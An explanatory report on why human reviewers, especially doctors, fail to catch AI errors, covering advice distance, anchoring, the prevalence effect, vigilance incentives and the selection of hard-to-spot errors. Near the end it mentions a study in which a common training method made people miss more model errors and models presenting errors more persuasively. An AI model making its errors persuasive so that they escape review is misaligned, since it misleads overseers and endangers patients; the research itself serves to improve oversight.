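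Other comparisons also favour the AI. O'Kane and colleagues cite one in which AI omitted less than clinicians but invented more. They also cite a study in which nurses left out of the written record about half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it did not omit important information. The final note may therefore be more complete with an AI draft than without one, even if the doctor adds nothing the AI left out.

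The objection is weaker for missing alerts, missing marks and withheld predictions. The last column below shows the share of misses that people would probably have made anyway, which is the miss rate without software divided by the miss rate with it.

| Study and what people missed | Missed without software | Missed when the software gave no warning | Share expected anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, unsafe medicines | 49% | 78% | 63% |
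| Alberdi and colleagues, visible cancers without marks | 46% | 67% | 69% |
| Nottingham team, cancers the AI did not mark | 29% | 61% | 48% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, needed treatments with the prediction withheld | 31% | 42% | 74% |

People would probably have made about half to three quarters of these mistakes without any software, and caught the rest. The students in Lyell's study caught 51% of the unsafe medicines unaided but only 22% when the software failed to warn them, a drop of more than half.

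All of these misses are evidence against relying on the advisory role as a safeguard, but the ones people would have made without the software are a much weaker argument against using it. The same students missed only 8% of the unsafe medicines when the alerts worked.

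## Why do plausible errors get past reviewers, and does expertise help?

A missing alert gives a doctor nothing to question. Wrong advice does, and to catch it she normally has to take four steps: suspect the advice, decide to check it, find the right answer, and override the AI. If she fails at any of them the error gets through, so her catch rate is a product of four shares:

catch rate = share she suspects × share of those she checks × share of those where she finds the truth × share of those she overrides

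A doctor who manages each step 80% of the time catches only 41% of the errors.

When an error is absurd, the reviewer completes the first three steps at once. An intensive care doctor who reads a twelvefold overdose knows immediately that it is wrong and roughly what the dose should be, so she only has to refuse it. When an error is plausible, the reviewer may not complete any of the steps. In the chest-pain case, the junior doctor had no reason to suspect the advice, and a recheck would have led her back to condition A. Even if she had arrived at condition E, she would still have had to overrule the system.

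Reviewers don't always follow this sequence. Some check everything out of habit, without needing to be suspicious first, and some reject advice without finding the correct answer.

### Suspicion depends on what the reviewer already thinks

A reviewer is likely to become suspicious when advice is far from her own opinion, a gap psychologists call advice distance. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2005) reported that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more.

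*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found that people gave less weight to very near and very distant advice than to advice in between. When the advice nearly matched their own estimate, they often left the estimate alone and became more confident in it. The paper's six experiments measured distance more finely than Yaniv had. He had asked people to date historical events and sorted the advice into near, intermediate and far, which was too coarse to show what happens when advice is very close.

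People give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate, but it can still move them further than closer advice would. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%. Advice of 20% might move the doctor halfway, to 15%. Advice of 60% might move the doctor only 30% of the way, but that is still a move to 25%. Schultze and colleagues found that people moved further in total when the advice was further away.

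The main obstacle to catching errors is that people judge advice by its distance from their own opinion, not from the truth. If a patient's real risk is 30% and the doctor thinks it is 10%, wrong advice of 12% will reassure her, while correct advice of 30% will seem doubtful. A plausible error will often be close to what she already believes, because she could have made it herself. It then escapes suspicion and gives her a reason to feel sure. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study in which 50 GPs assessed skin lesions, wrong information from a supposed AI cut the rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the GPs' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

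When advice is far from their own estimate, doctors may also discount it less than volunteers in psychology experiments do. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, had 157 GPs estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 vignettes, then showed them the figure from QCancer, a validated risk calculator. On average, the GPs' first estimates were 16.5 percentage points away from the calculator's, and the GPs moved 10.2 points towards it. Each extra point of difference moved them about 0.8 points further when the gap was small, and still about 0.6 points further when the gap was 50 points.

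Pálfi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which experienced GPs said they ignored a cancer calculator when it conflicted with their own judgement. In Pálfi and colleagues' experiment, GPs left their estimate unchanged in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure outright in 27%.

QCancer is a good calculator, so the GPs were mostly right to move towards it, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated a faulty one. But there is reason to expect that they would have followed that too. *Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is* shows that discounting advice far from one's own estimate can be rational for someone who knows her own competence better than the adviser's, because the distance is then a sign of a poor adviser. By the same logic, a doctor who is sure the adviser is good should conclude from a large gap between their estimates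 that her own is wrong.

In all of these experiments, participants gave an opinion before seeing the advice. Much clinical software shows its answer immediately, so a doctor may never form her own view to compare with it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes researchers who found that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians did too, especially when they first read an explanation from an LLM.

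### Checking, and knowing enough to check

A reviewer who suspects an error still has to decide whether pursuing it is worth her time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Half the workers only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while the other half also had to find the right figure and type it in.

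The workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, but these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment). They were more reluctant to reject any figure, but about as good at telling right figures from wrong ones.

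The experiment made overriding the AI more work, not checking it, but a worker who expects extra work from overriding may not look very hard for a reason to do it. A doctor with an AI-drafted reply faces much the same choice, because sending the draft takes one click while fixing it means writing.

The workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others:

| Error in the AI's figure | Caught |
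|---|---|
| Misspelt value, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

A worker could catch a confused digit by comparing two numbers, but she had to understand the rules to catch the last kind of error. Beck and colleagues had explained the rules in a tutorial and printed them at the bottom of every screen. The low rate seems to come largely from one difficult table, so 31% is only a rough figure for errors of this kind. Many workers apparently checked the figures but could not tell that they were wrong. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference.

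The same lack of knowledge also made the workers reject good advice. One figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing that companies can account for purchased electricity in two ways. 21% of the workers accepted the figure.

### The AI's answer affects the check

A doctor who checks an AI's answer has already seen it, and a number that people have seen tends to pull their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring in pathology experts, who estimated tumour-cell percentages first alone and then with AI. Across all the images, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 in their final estimates, and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

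The experts did give bad advice less weight. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own, its weight was 0.74. When it was further from the truth, its weight fell to 0.30. For the second case, the fitted equation is:

final estimate = 2.2 + 0.64 × own first estimate + 0.30 × AI's estimate

Suppose a pathologist looks at a sample alone and correctly estimates that 20% of its cells are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 50%, which she considers much too high. The equation predicts that she will settle on about 30%, probably thinking she has corrected the AI's error. One common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells and can miss a mutation below that level, so she would now accept a sample that she would have ruled out on her first estimate.

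Rosbach and colleagues used that 25% line to decide which estimates were correct. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the experts moved their first estimate across the line to agree with the AI. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

Under the time pressure of a ten-second countdown, the AI's weight in the experts' estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The experts gave up a correct assessment equally often with and without the countdown (19 times in 280 in each condition), but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

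These weights probably overstate the anchoring. The two rounds were two weeks apart, and nobody repeated the task without AI. An expert who looks at an image again will give a somewhat different answer anyway. If her first estimate was poor, her second will tend to be nearer the truth, and so nearer to a good AI estimate, even if she ignored the AI. This affects the 0.74 most. It is a weaker explanation for the pull of bad advice, though some of the 0.30 may also come from the second look.

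### Absurd errors as warnings

An absurd error may help a doctor even after she rejects it, because she learns from it that the system can fail badly. Two older experiments with target-detection tasks support this idea. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had an explanation of why it might err.

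Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave some participants an aid that missed easy-to-see targets and others an aid that failed only on hard items. Participants who saw the easy failures trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the hard items as well. Failures on hard items damaged trust much less, presumably because people either did not notice them or thought them excusable.

An AI that makes only plausible errors can keep its users' trust while misleading them. If it occasionally made an obvious error too, such as recommending a pregnancy test for a man with a broken wrist, they would be warier of all its other recommendations.

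But such wariness is indiscriminate. In the 2006 experiments, participants who lost trust performed worse overall because they also rejected good advice on the items where they most needed help. Rejecting correct advice from a machine can be as dangerous as following wrong advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

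More recent experiments also suggest that errors make people more cautious only if people find out about them. Beck and colleagues started half of their workers with three wrong figures and the other half with three right ones. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how they treated the remaining seven figures. The workers apparently received no feedback on the first three, so those who had missed the errors had no reason to become suspicious. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants did learn which diagrams the AI had failed on, and failures on easy diagrams lowered their bids no more than failures on hard ones. A hard failure therefore also seems to count against the AI if people find out about it.

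The workers who had expressed sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate than those who liked it. This result may not apply to hospitals. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so a habit of saying "incorrect" helped. The same habit would lower a doctor's accuracy if most of the advice she saw was right.

### Can bad outcomes replace the warning?

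A doctor who follows wrong advice may still see what happens to the patient. If patients an AI calls unsuitable for a drug keep recovering on it, she should eventually notice the error. Vinas and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented illness, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups responded the same way. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

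| | Working drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, their own decisions helped make the labels look right. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others, so about 65% of the first group recovered, compared with only about 48% of the second. Anyone who compared the two groups without accounting for who had received the drug would have concluded that the AI was correct.

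That cannot explain the second experiment, in which the same share of patients recovered whether or not the physicians gave them the drug. The physicians left 63% of the "barely sensitive" patients untreated, so they had a good comparison. On average, about 8 of the 11 treated patients in that group recovered, as did about 13 of the 19 untreated ones. The physicians still rated the drug at 47 for these patients, when the right answer was 0. Those who gave the drug more often also tended to think it worked better. The physicians seem to have remembered the patients who took the drug and recovered, and paid too little attention to those who recovered without it.

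Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The disease did not exist, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But deference is easier to justify in the physicians' treatment decisions than in their ratings of what the drug had done for the patients they had just seen. The study also relied on an online sample of participants who reported their own profession.

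In other ways, the experiment made learning easier than it is in practice. The physicians saw 60 patients in a row with the same disease and learned each outcome immediately. An emergency doctor may never learn what happened to a patient she admitted, and when a patient does badly, the illness is often enough to explain it. Bad outcomes therefore give a weaker warning than an absurd error does, at least to a doctor working alone. A hospital that compared hundreds of outcomes would have a better chance of finding the fault.

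### What expertise protects against

Experience helped in several of the clinical experiments. For example, the very experienced radiologists who resisted false mammogram categories could read the image well enough to find the correct category themselves.

But experience can also make people less willing to take advice of any kind. Rosbach and colleagues scored each expert's reliance on the AI from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted its estimate). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, so experts with over 15 years in the job scored almost 0.2 lower than those with under five. The score combines good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether the more experienced experts rejected mainly the AI's errors or its correct advice too. Among the endoscopists in the study by Reverberi and colleagues, wrong advice reduced the experts' accuracy more than the non-experts'.

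Outside medicine, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, where the correct answer was visible, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%.

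Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the paper's statistical model. These rates of negative consultation leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. Many members of the public probably had, since they got only 52% of the practice images right, about what they would have scored by guessing at random. The cadets got 77% right. If both groups had done as well on the main task as in practice, about 69% of the cadets' answers would have been right after wrong advice, compared with 34% of the public's. The real figures were probably lower, because the practice images had no time limit, but the cadets' advantage must have been larger than the published percentages suggest.

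Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. But the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so people must have kept their first answer nearly every time its advice was correct. In most of those cases, their first answer was probably already right, so they had nothing to change.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped. The cadets knew more about AI, and they switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whereas the description made little difference to the public. Yet neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The result for practice scores is weak evidence that skill doesn't help, because skilled people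 start with more right answers and so have more to lose, even if they give up a smaller share. The two groups are also hard to compare because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

If catching errors depends on skill at the task itself, that would also explain why medical training helped the physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome so little. In similar earlier experiments by Vinas and colleagues, anonymous internet users followed the false labels just as the physicians did. The physicians' years of practice gave them no advantage because none of it concerned this disease or this drug.

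Expertise helps a reviewer catch an AI's error only if she knows more than the AI about the point it got wrong. Her overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether she does. Suppose a specialist is right in 90% of cases and an AI in 95%. If the AI's mistakes fall at random, she would get about 90% of those cases right on her own, so she has a good chance of catching the mistakes even though the AI is more accurate overall. If the mistakes fall mostly on cases that specialists also find hard, she might get only 30% of them right on her own, and checking more carefully won't help where she doesn't know the answer.

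In the chest-pain case, an experienced cardiologist might have seen a faint sign of condition E on the ECG that the junior doctor had never learned to look for. But if E doesn't show up on an ECG or in blood tests, the cardiologist would have had the same evidence as the system, and she would probably have started the same treatment with more confidence.

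## If AI errs less often, does it matter that people catch a smaller share?

It matters less than how many errors get through. Patients can be safer with an AI whose mistakes are hard to catch, provided it makes few enough of them. The number that nobody stops is:

missed errors = number of cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same expression in a model of people who check an AI's output. If the AI errs with probability p and the reviewer corrects a share q of its errors, the final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q).

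### Two invented advisers

Suppose reviewers catch 82% of absurd errors and 27% of plausible ones. These rates come from the paediatric discharge trial, but its two types of error matched these categories only loosely, so the example is illustrative. Suppose also that a hospital replaces an older system, adviser A, with a more accurate one, adviser B.

| Per 1,000 cases | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
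| Absurd errors | 80 | 2 |
| Plausible errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors caught | 71 | 6.5 |
| Errors missed | 29 | 13.5 |
| Catch rate | 71% | about a third |

With adviser B, errors fall by four-fifths, but missed errors fall only by about half, because reviewers were already catching about 64 of the 78 absurd errors that adviser B avoids. It is fair to call adviser B safer, since about 15 fewer patients in every 1,000 receive wrong advice that nobody stops, and also fair to say that the doctor's review now does very little, since it stops six or seven errors instead of 71.

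The result depends heavily on the assumed mix of errors. If adviser B's 20 errors had the same mix as adviser A's, reviewers would still catch 71% of them and miss about six.

The answer also depends on how much the hospital uses adviser B. If it used adviser B for more than about twice as many cases, more errors would get through than before. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example, in which AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

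### When review does more harm than good

Reviewers also reject good advice. Suppose they reject 5% of it, and each rejection turns a right decision into a wrong one. With adviser A, reviewers then stop 71 errors but reject 45 good recommendations, so wrong decisions fall from 100 to 74. With adviser B, they stop 6.5 errors but reject 49 good recommendations, so wrong decisions rise from 20 to about 63. On these numbers, the hospital would make fewer wrong decisions if it let adviser B decide alone.

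If all mistakes are equally harmful, review helps when:

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false rejection rate

For review to do better than break even, the AI's error rate has to be higher than the false rejection rate divided by the sum of the false rejection rate and the catch rate. That threshold is about 7% for adviser A, which errs in 10% of cases, and about 13% for adviser B, which errs in 2%. To break even with adviser B, reviewers would have to reject no more than about one in 150 good recommendations.

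Mistakes are rarely equally harmful, though. We can account for this by multiplying the left side by the harm of following a wrong recommendation and the right side by the harm of rejecting a good one. Reviewing adviser B's recommendations is then worthwhile if the first harm is more than about 7.5 times the second. The ratio is easily that high if a rejection leads to a repeat blood test and a missed error could kill the patient, but it may not be if the doctor rejects a correct diagnosis and treats the wrong disease. Some rejections do no harm because the doctor's own choice is just as good.

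Measured rates can be less favourable than the invented 5%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If missing an error and objecting to a correct rating did equal harm, reviewers like these would improve on an AI only if it was wrong more than about 18% of the time.

In an experiment on heart sounds, doctors and medical students using a mostly accurate AI did worse than the AI alone. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then in 60%, 50% and finally none of the cases in later blocks. In the first block, participants using the AI scored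 81%, nine points below the AI alone, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct advice. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than participants did before seeing its advice.

People can catch a larger share of an AI's errors and still be less accurate overall. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, people received the AI's advice. When it contradicted their own view, they rejected 80% of the wrong advice but seldom switched when the advice was right. In the other, a person and the AI decided separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. The second person rejected 47% of the AI's wrong answers, but this arrangement was more accurate overall because it kept more of the AI's right answers.

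Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assumes that each lookup takes 3 minutes and each missed error wastes 10 hours. With those figures, checking every line of a draft saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5%. A reviewer who applied that rule would check everything from adviser A and nothing from adviser B. When the researchers gave an AI reviewer the same figures, it did roughly this, checking either everything or nothing and switching near the 4.5% rate.

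### Rare errors are easier to miss

The example kept the two catch rates fixed at 82% and 27%, but both may fall as errors become rarer. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people's miss rate in that task was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did.

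*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that radiologists, too, missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rarer. Researchers slipped extra mammograms into the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice, where only about 1% of the women had cancer even with the additions. For comparison, six of the radiologists read a laboratory set with many more cancers. They presumably knew the laboratory reading was a test, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

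The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. An AI that errs in 2% of cases may make any particular kind of error far less often than that.

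Not every study finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarer lesions did not lead to more misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

People may catch a smaller share of errors because they have become less willing to report them, not because they have become worse at recognising them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed more targets as targets became rarer, but they also raised fewer false alarms. They had become less willing to say that a target was there. Pooling several people's answers did not remove the effect, because they all shared this reluctance.

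For a reviewer of adviser B, that reluctance could be useful. Suppose she now rejects only 1% of good advice instead of 5%, and is as good as before at telling good advice from bad. By the standard signal detection model, she would catch about three of the 20 errors instead of 6.5, but wrongly reject about 10 good recommendations instead of 49. Her patients would be better off despite the lower catch rate, because wrong decisions would fall from about 63 to 27.

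People may also miss rare errors because their attention wanders, which is less reassuring than if they had made a sensible judgement about which errors are worth looking for. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

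### The prevalence effect with AI advice

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rare AI errors are harder to catch. Online workers judged whether an image contained a perfect T among similar shapes, and a simulated AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a perfect T. In the main test, 208 participants used an AI whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%.

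| AI's accuracy | Correct answers from simply copying the AI | Correct answers from people using it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

(Copying the AI scores better than its stated accuracy because a third of its errors put the box on the wrong shape in an image that did contain a T. The answer "yes" was still right.)

People did better with the more accurate AI, but they also improved less on its performance, and when it was 95% accurate they added almost nothing. Some of the errors they missed were easy to spot. When the AI boxed a wrong shape in an image with no T, participants only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. Nearly everyone caught these errors when the AI was often wrong, but participants caught them significantly less often with the 95% accurate AI than with the 50% accurate one. The pattern was inconsistent in later experiments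 with less carefully selected workers, where some groups caught these errors more often with a more accurate AI.

The mix of errors mattered too. With a 90% accurate AI, participants caught 89% of the easy errors when those made up two thirds of all errors, but 50% when they made up one third. They also caught more of the hard errors, in which the AI had overlooked a T, when easy errors were common (44% against 26%), though that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, reviewers might catch fewer than 27% of adviser B's plausible errors, because they would see few absurd ones to keep them alert.

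Other evidence suggests that such alertness is weak or short-lived. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), after people dismissed advice that contradicted something they were almost sure of, their shift towards the AI's next recommendation was smaller than usual by less than one percentage point. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found that visible failures could get people to start checking again, but the effect did not always last.

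### Less effort with a better AI

Reviewers may also check less because they know the AI is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter an almost perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. After some practice with feedback, each recruiter judged the last 32 applicants without feedback.

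| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per applicant | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

The recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, the experiment's clearest result, but they did not open significantly more sections.

It is much less certain that the recruiters with the weaker AI also made better decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage was borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He adds that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as numbers, for example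 "a few mistakes" against "some mistakes", so it is unclear which the recruiters were responding to.

Collins also points out that the 85% AI would have done better without the recruiters, who reduced its accuracy to 74%. The published averages imply that, in every 100 applications, recruiters overruled it about eight times when it was wrong and 18 times when it was right, so they caught about half of its 15 errors. The same calculation for the 75% AI suggests that recruiters caught 24 of its 25 errors and rejected 23 correct recommendations. People who were right only 72% of the time unaided are unlikely to have caught so many errors, so these figures are rough at best. But they fit the idea that recruiters examined the weaker AI's advice more closely.

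Physicians may also check more when an AI is less reliable. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports that, with some kinds of explanation, they took longer when a conversational AI was less reliable. Their diagnoses were still more accurate with the more reliable AI.

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter checks an application only if she doubts the AI's advice enough to justify the effort, and checking always reveals the right answer. Suppose she checks whenever the advice has less than a 90% chance of being right. At 85%, she checks and makes no mistakes, but at 95%, she stops checking and is wrong 5% of the time. This drop in accuracy depends on her being able to find the right answer by checking, which she can't do for many plausible errors.

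Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from a different model, in which a worker divides limited effort among projects. A better AI always improves the joint result if she judges its ability correctly. But if she overrates it, she may reduce her effort so much that the result gets worse. Matzen and colleagues found some support for this among participants whose AI was right only half the time. Those who overestimated its accuracy correctly answered 67% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly.

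Paying people to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as AI errs less often. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. If an employer pays a reviewer for each correct result, checking earns her more only when the AI is wrong. When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the payment must be five times as large to give her the same reason to check. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment scheme based only on the results' accuracy avoids the problem, because the pay needed grows without limit as errors become rarer. Doctors have other reasons to be careful, including their patients and their licences, so the theorem applies less directly to them than to paid data labellers.

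A very reliable AI may also leave reviewers with less skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who gain skill by diagnosing the AI's failures and lose it on cases where they leave the thinking to the AI. Suppose diagnosing one failure builds ten times as much skill as workers lose on one case they leave to the AI. To keep their skill, they must stay fully engaged in half of all cases if the AI fails in 10% of them, and in 83% if it fails in 2%.

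### Which errors remain

Catch rates can fall even if reviewers stay just as careful and skilled. When reviewers notice an error, they can report it, and the developers can fix its cause. Errors that nobody notices don't get reported, so over time the noticeable errors disappear faster than the hard-to-spot ones.

Suppose adviser A's developers each year eliminate half the errors that reviewers catch and none of those they miss. After five years, absurd errors fall from 80 to about 6 per 1,000 cases and plausible ones from 20 to about 10. The overall catch rate drops from 71% to 47%, although reviewers still catch 82% of absurd errors and 27% of plausible ones.

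This selection effect does no harm by itself, because missed errors also fall, from 29 to about 8. But it can make the system look safer than it is. A hospital that counts only the errors its staff report would see errors fall by 90%, from 71 to about 7, while the errors that reach patients fall by 72%.

Staff may fail to report even a serious fault. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, yet only six of the 48 participants said afterwards that they had noticed a decline. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system, 18 participants reported one.

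Yin and colleagues suggest checking reviewers' vigilance with past AI errors that people corrected, which they say preserves the natural distribution of the AI's failures. But such a collection can include only errors that somebody caught, so reviewers would probably do better on the test than on the errors that still get through.

But developers can compare an AI's diagnoses with later laboratory results instead of relying on reviewers' reports, and this will expose plausible errors as well as absurd ones. Better medical knowledge should also reduce both kinds. The strength of the selection effect therefore depends on how developers find errors, including whether they train the AI on human ratings.

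### Are plausible errors small errors?

Plausible errors may be easy to miss because many are close to the right answer, in which case missing them would do little harm. This is a serious objection to worrying about low catch rates. It works well for doses, because harm grows with distance from the right answer, so the worst errors are also the easiest to see. If the AI in the Imperial simulation had recommended slightly too much noradrenaline instead of a huge overdose, hardly any doctor would have objected, but the patient would probably have come to no harm. The doctor could also have seen her blood pressure on the monitor and adjusted the dose.

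In the example, the size of the harm affects the comparison between the two advisers more than any other factor. The table counts each error of the less harmful kind as one unit of harm.

| Harm done by missed errors | Adviser A | Adviser B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally harmful | 29 | 13.5 | 53% |
| Absurd errors ten times as harmful | 159 | 17 | 89% |
| Plausible errors ten times as harmful | 160 | 132 | 18% |

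Adviser B is a bigger improvement than you would expect from its fivefold drop in errors if absurd errors do most of the harm, but it is hardly an improvement if plausible errors do.

The paediatric discharge trial supports the objection, since assessors rated none of the errors left in its records as seriously consequential. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people checking the work of AI agents that operate computers missed errors that were "small but impactful".

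Even a small numerical error can do harm if a decision depends on a cut-off, such as the minimum of 25% tumour cells that a DNA test needs.

The objection fails most clearly for diagnoses, because two illnesses can look alike and need very different treatment. Diabetic ketoacidosis in a child can look like a stomach bug, but it needs urgent hospital care, while a stomach bug usually needs fluids and rest. A heart recording that an AI wrongly labels normal may differ from a healthy one only by a faint murmur, however serious that murmur is for the patient. In the chest-pain case, the treatment for the plausible diagnosis was very risky for the patient.

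## What has happened to human checking as models have become stronger?

Human checking has probably become harder, although the direct evidence comes from older models. Between 2020 and 2023, language models' errors went from obvious to plausible. An experiment published in 2024 showed that a common way of training models can make people miss more of the models' errors. No study appears to have followed the same reviewers from one generation of models to the next, so it is unknown whether doctors catch a smaller share of errors from 2026 models than they did from 2023 models.

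The share of AI errors that reviewers catch can fall for two reasons. The errors may become less absurd, so that reviewers face more of the kind they usually miss, even if their skill hasn't changed. Or the AI may present its errors more persuasively, so that reviewers accept answers they would once have rejected. Different studies provide the evidence for each.

### From useless answers to plausible ones

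*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. The oldest was a 2020 version of GPT-3, and the most advanced was GPT-4, from 2023. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue a text, while others had been trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

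Zhou and colleagues gave the models five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and rearranging information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, excuses and text that did not answer the question.

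Larger models with more instruction training gave more correct answers. They also gave more incorrect answers than the raw models, because they avoided questions much less often, and GPT-4 almost never avoided one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused this by penalising answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

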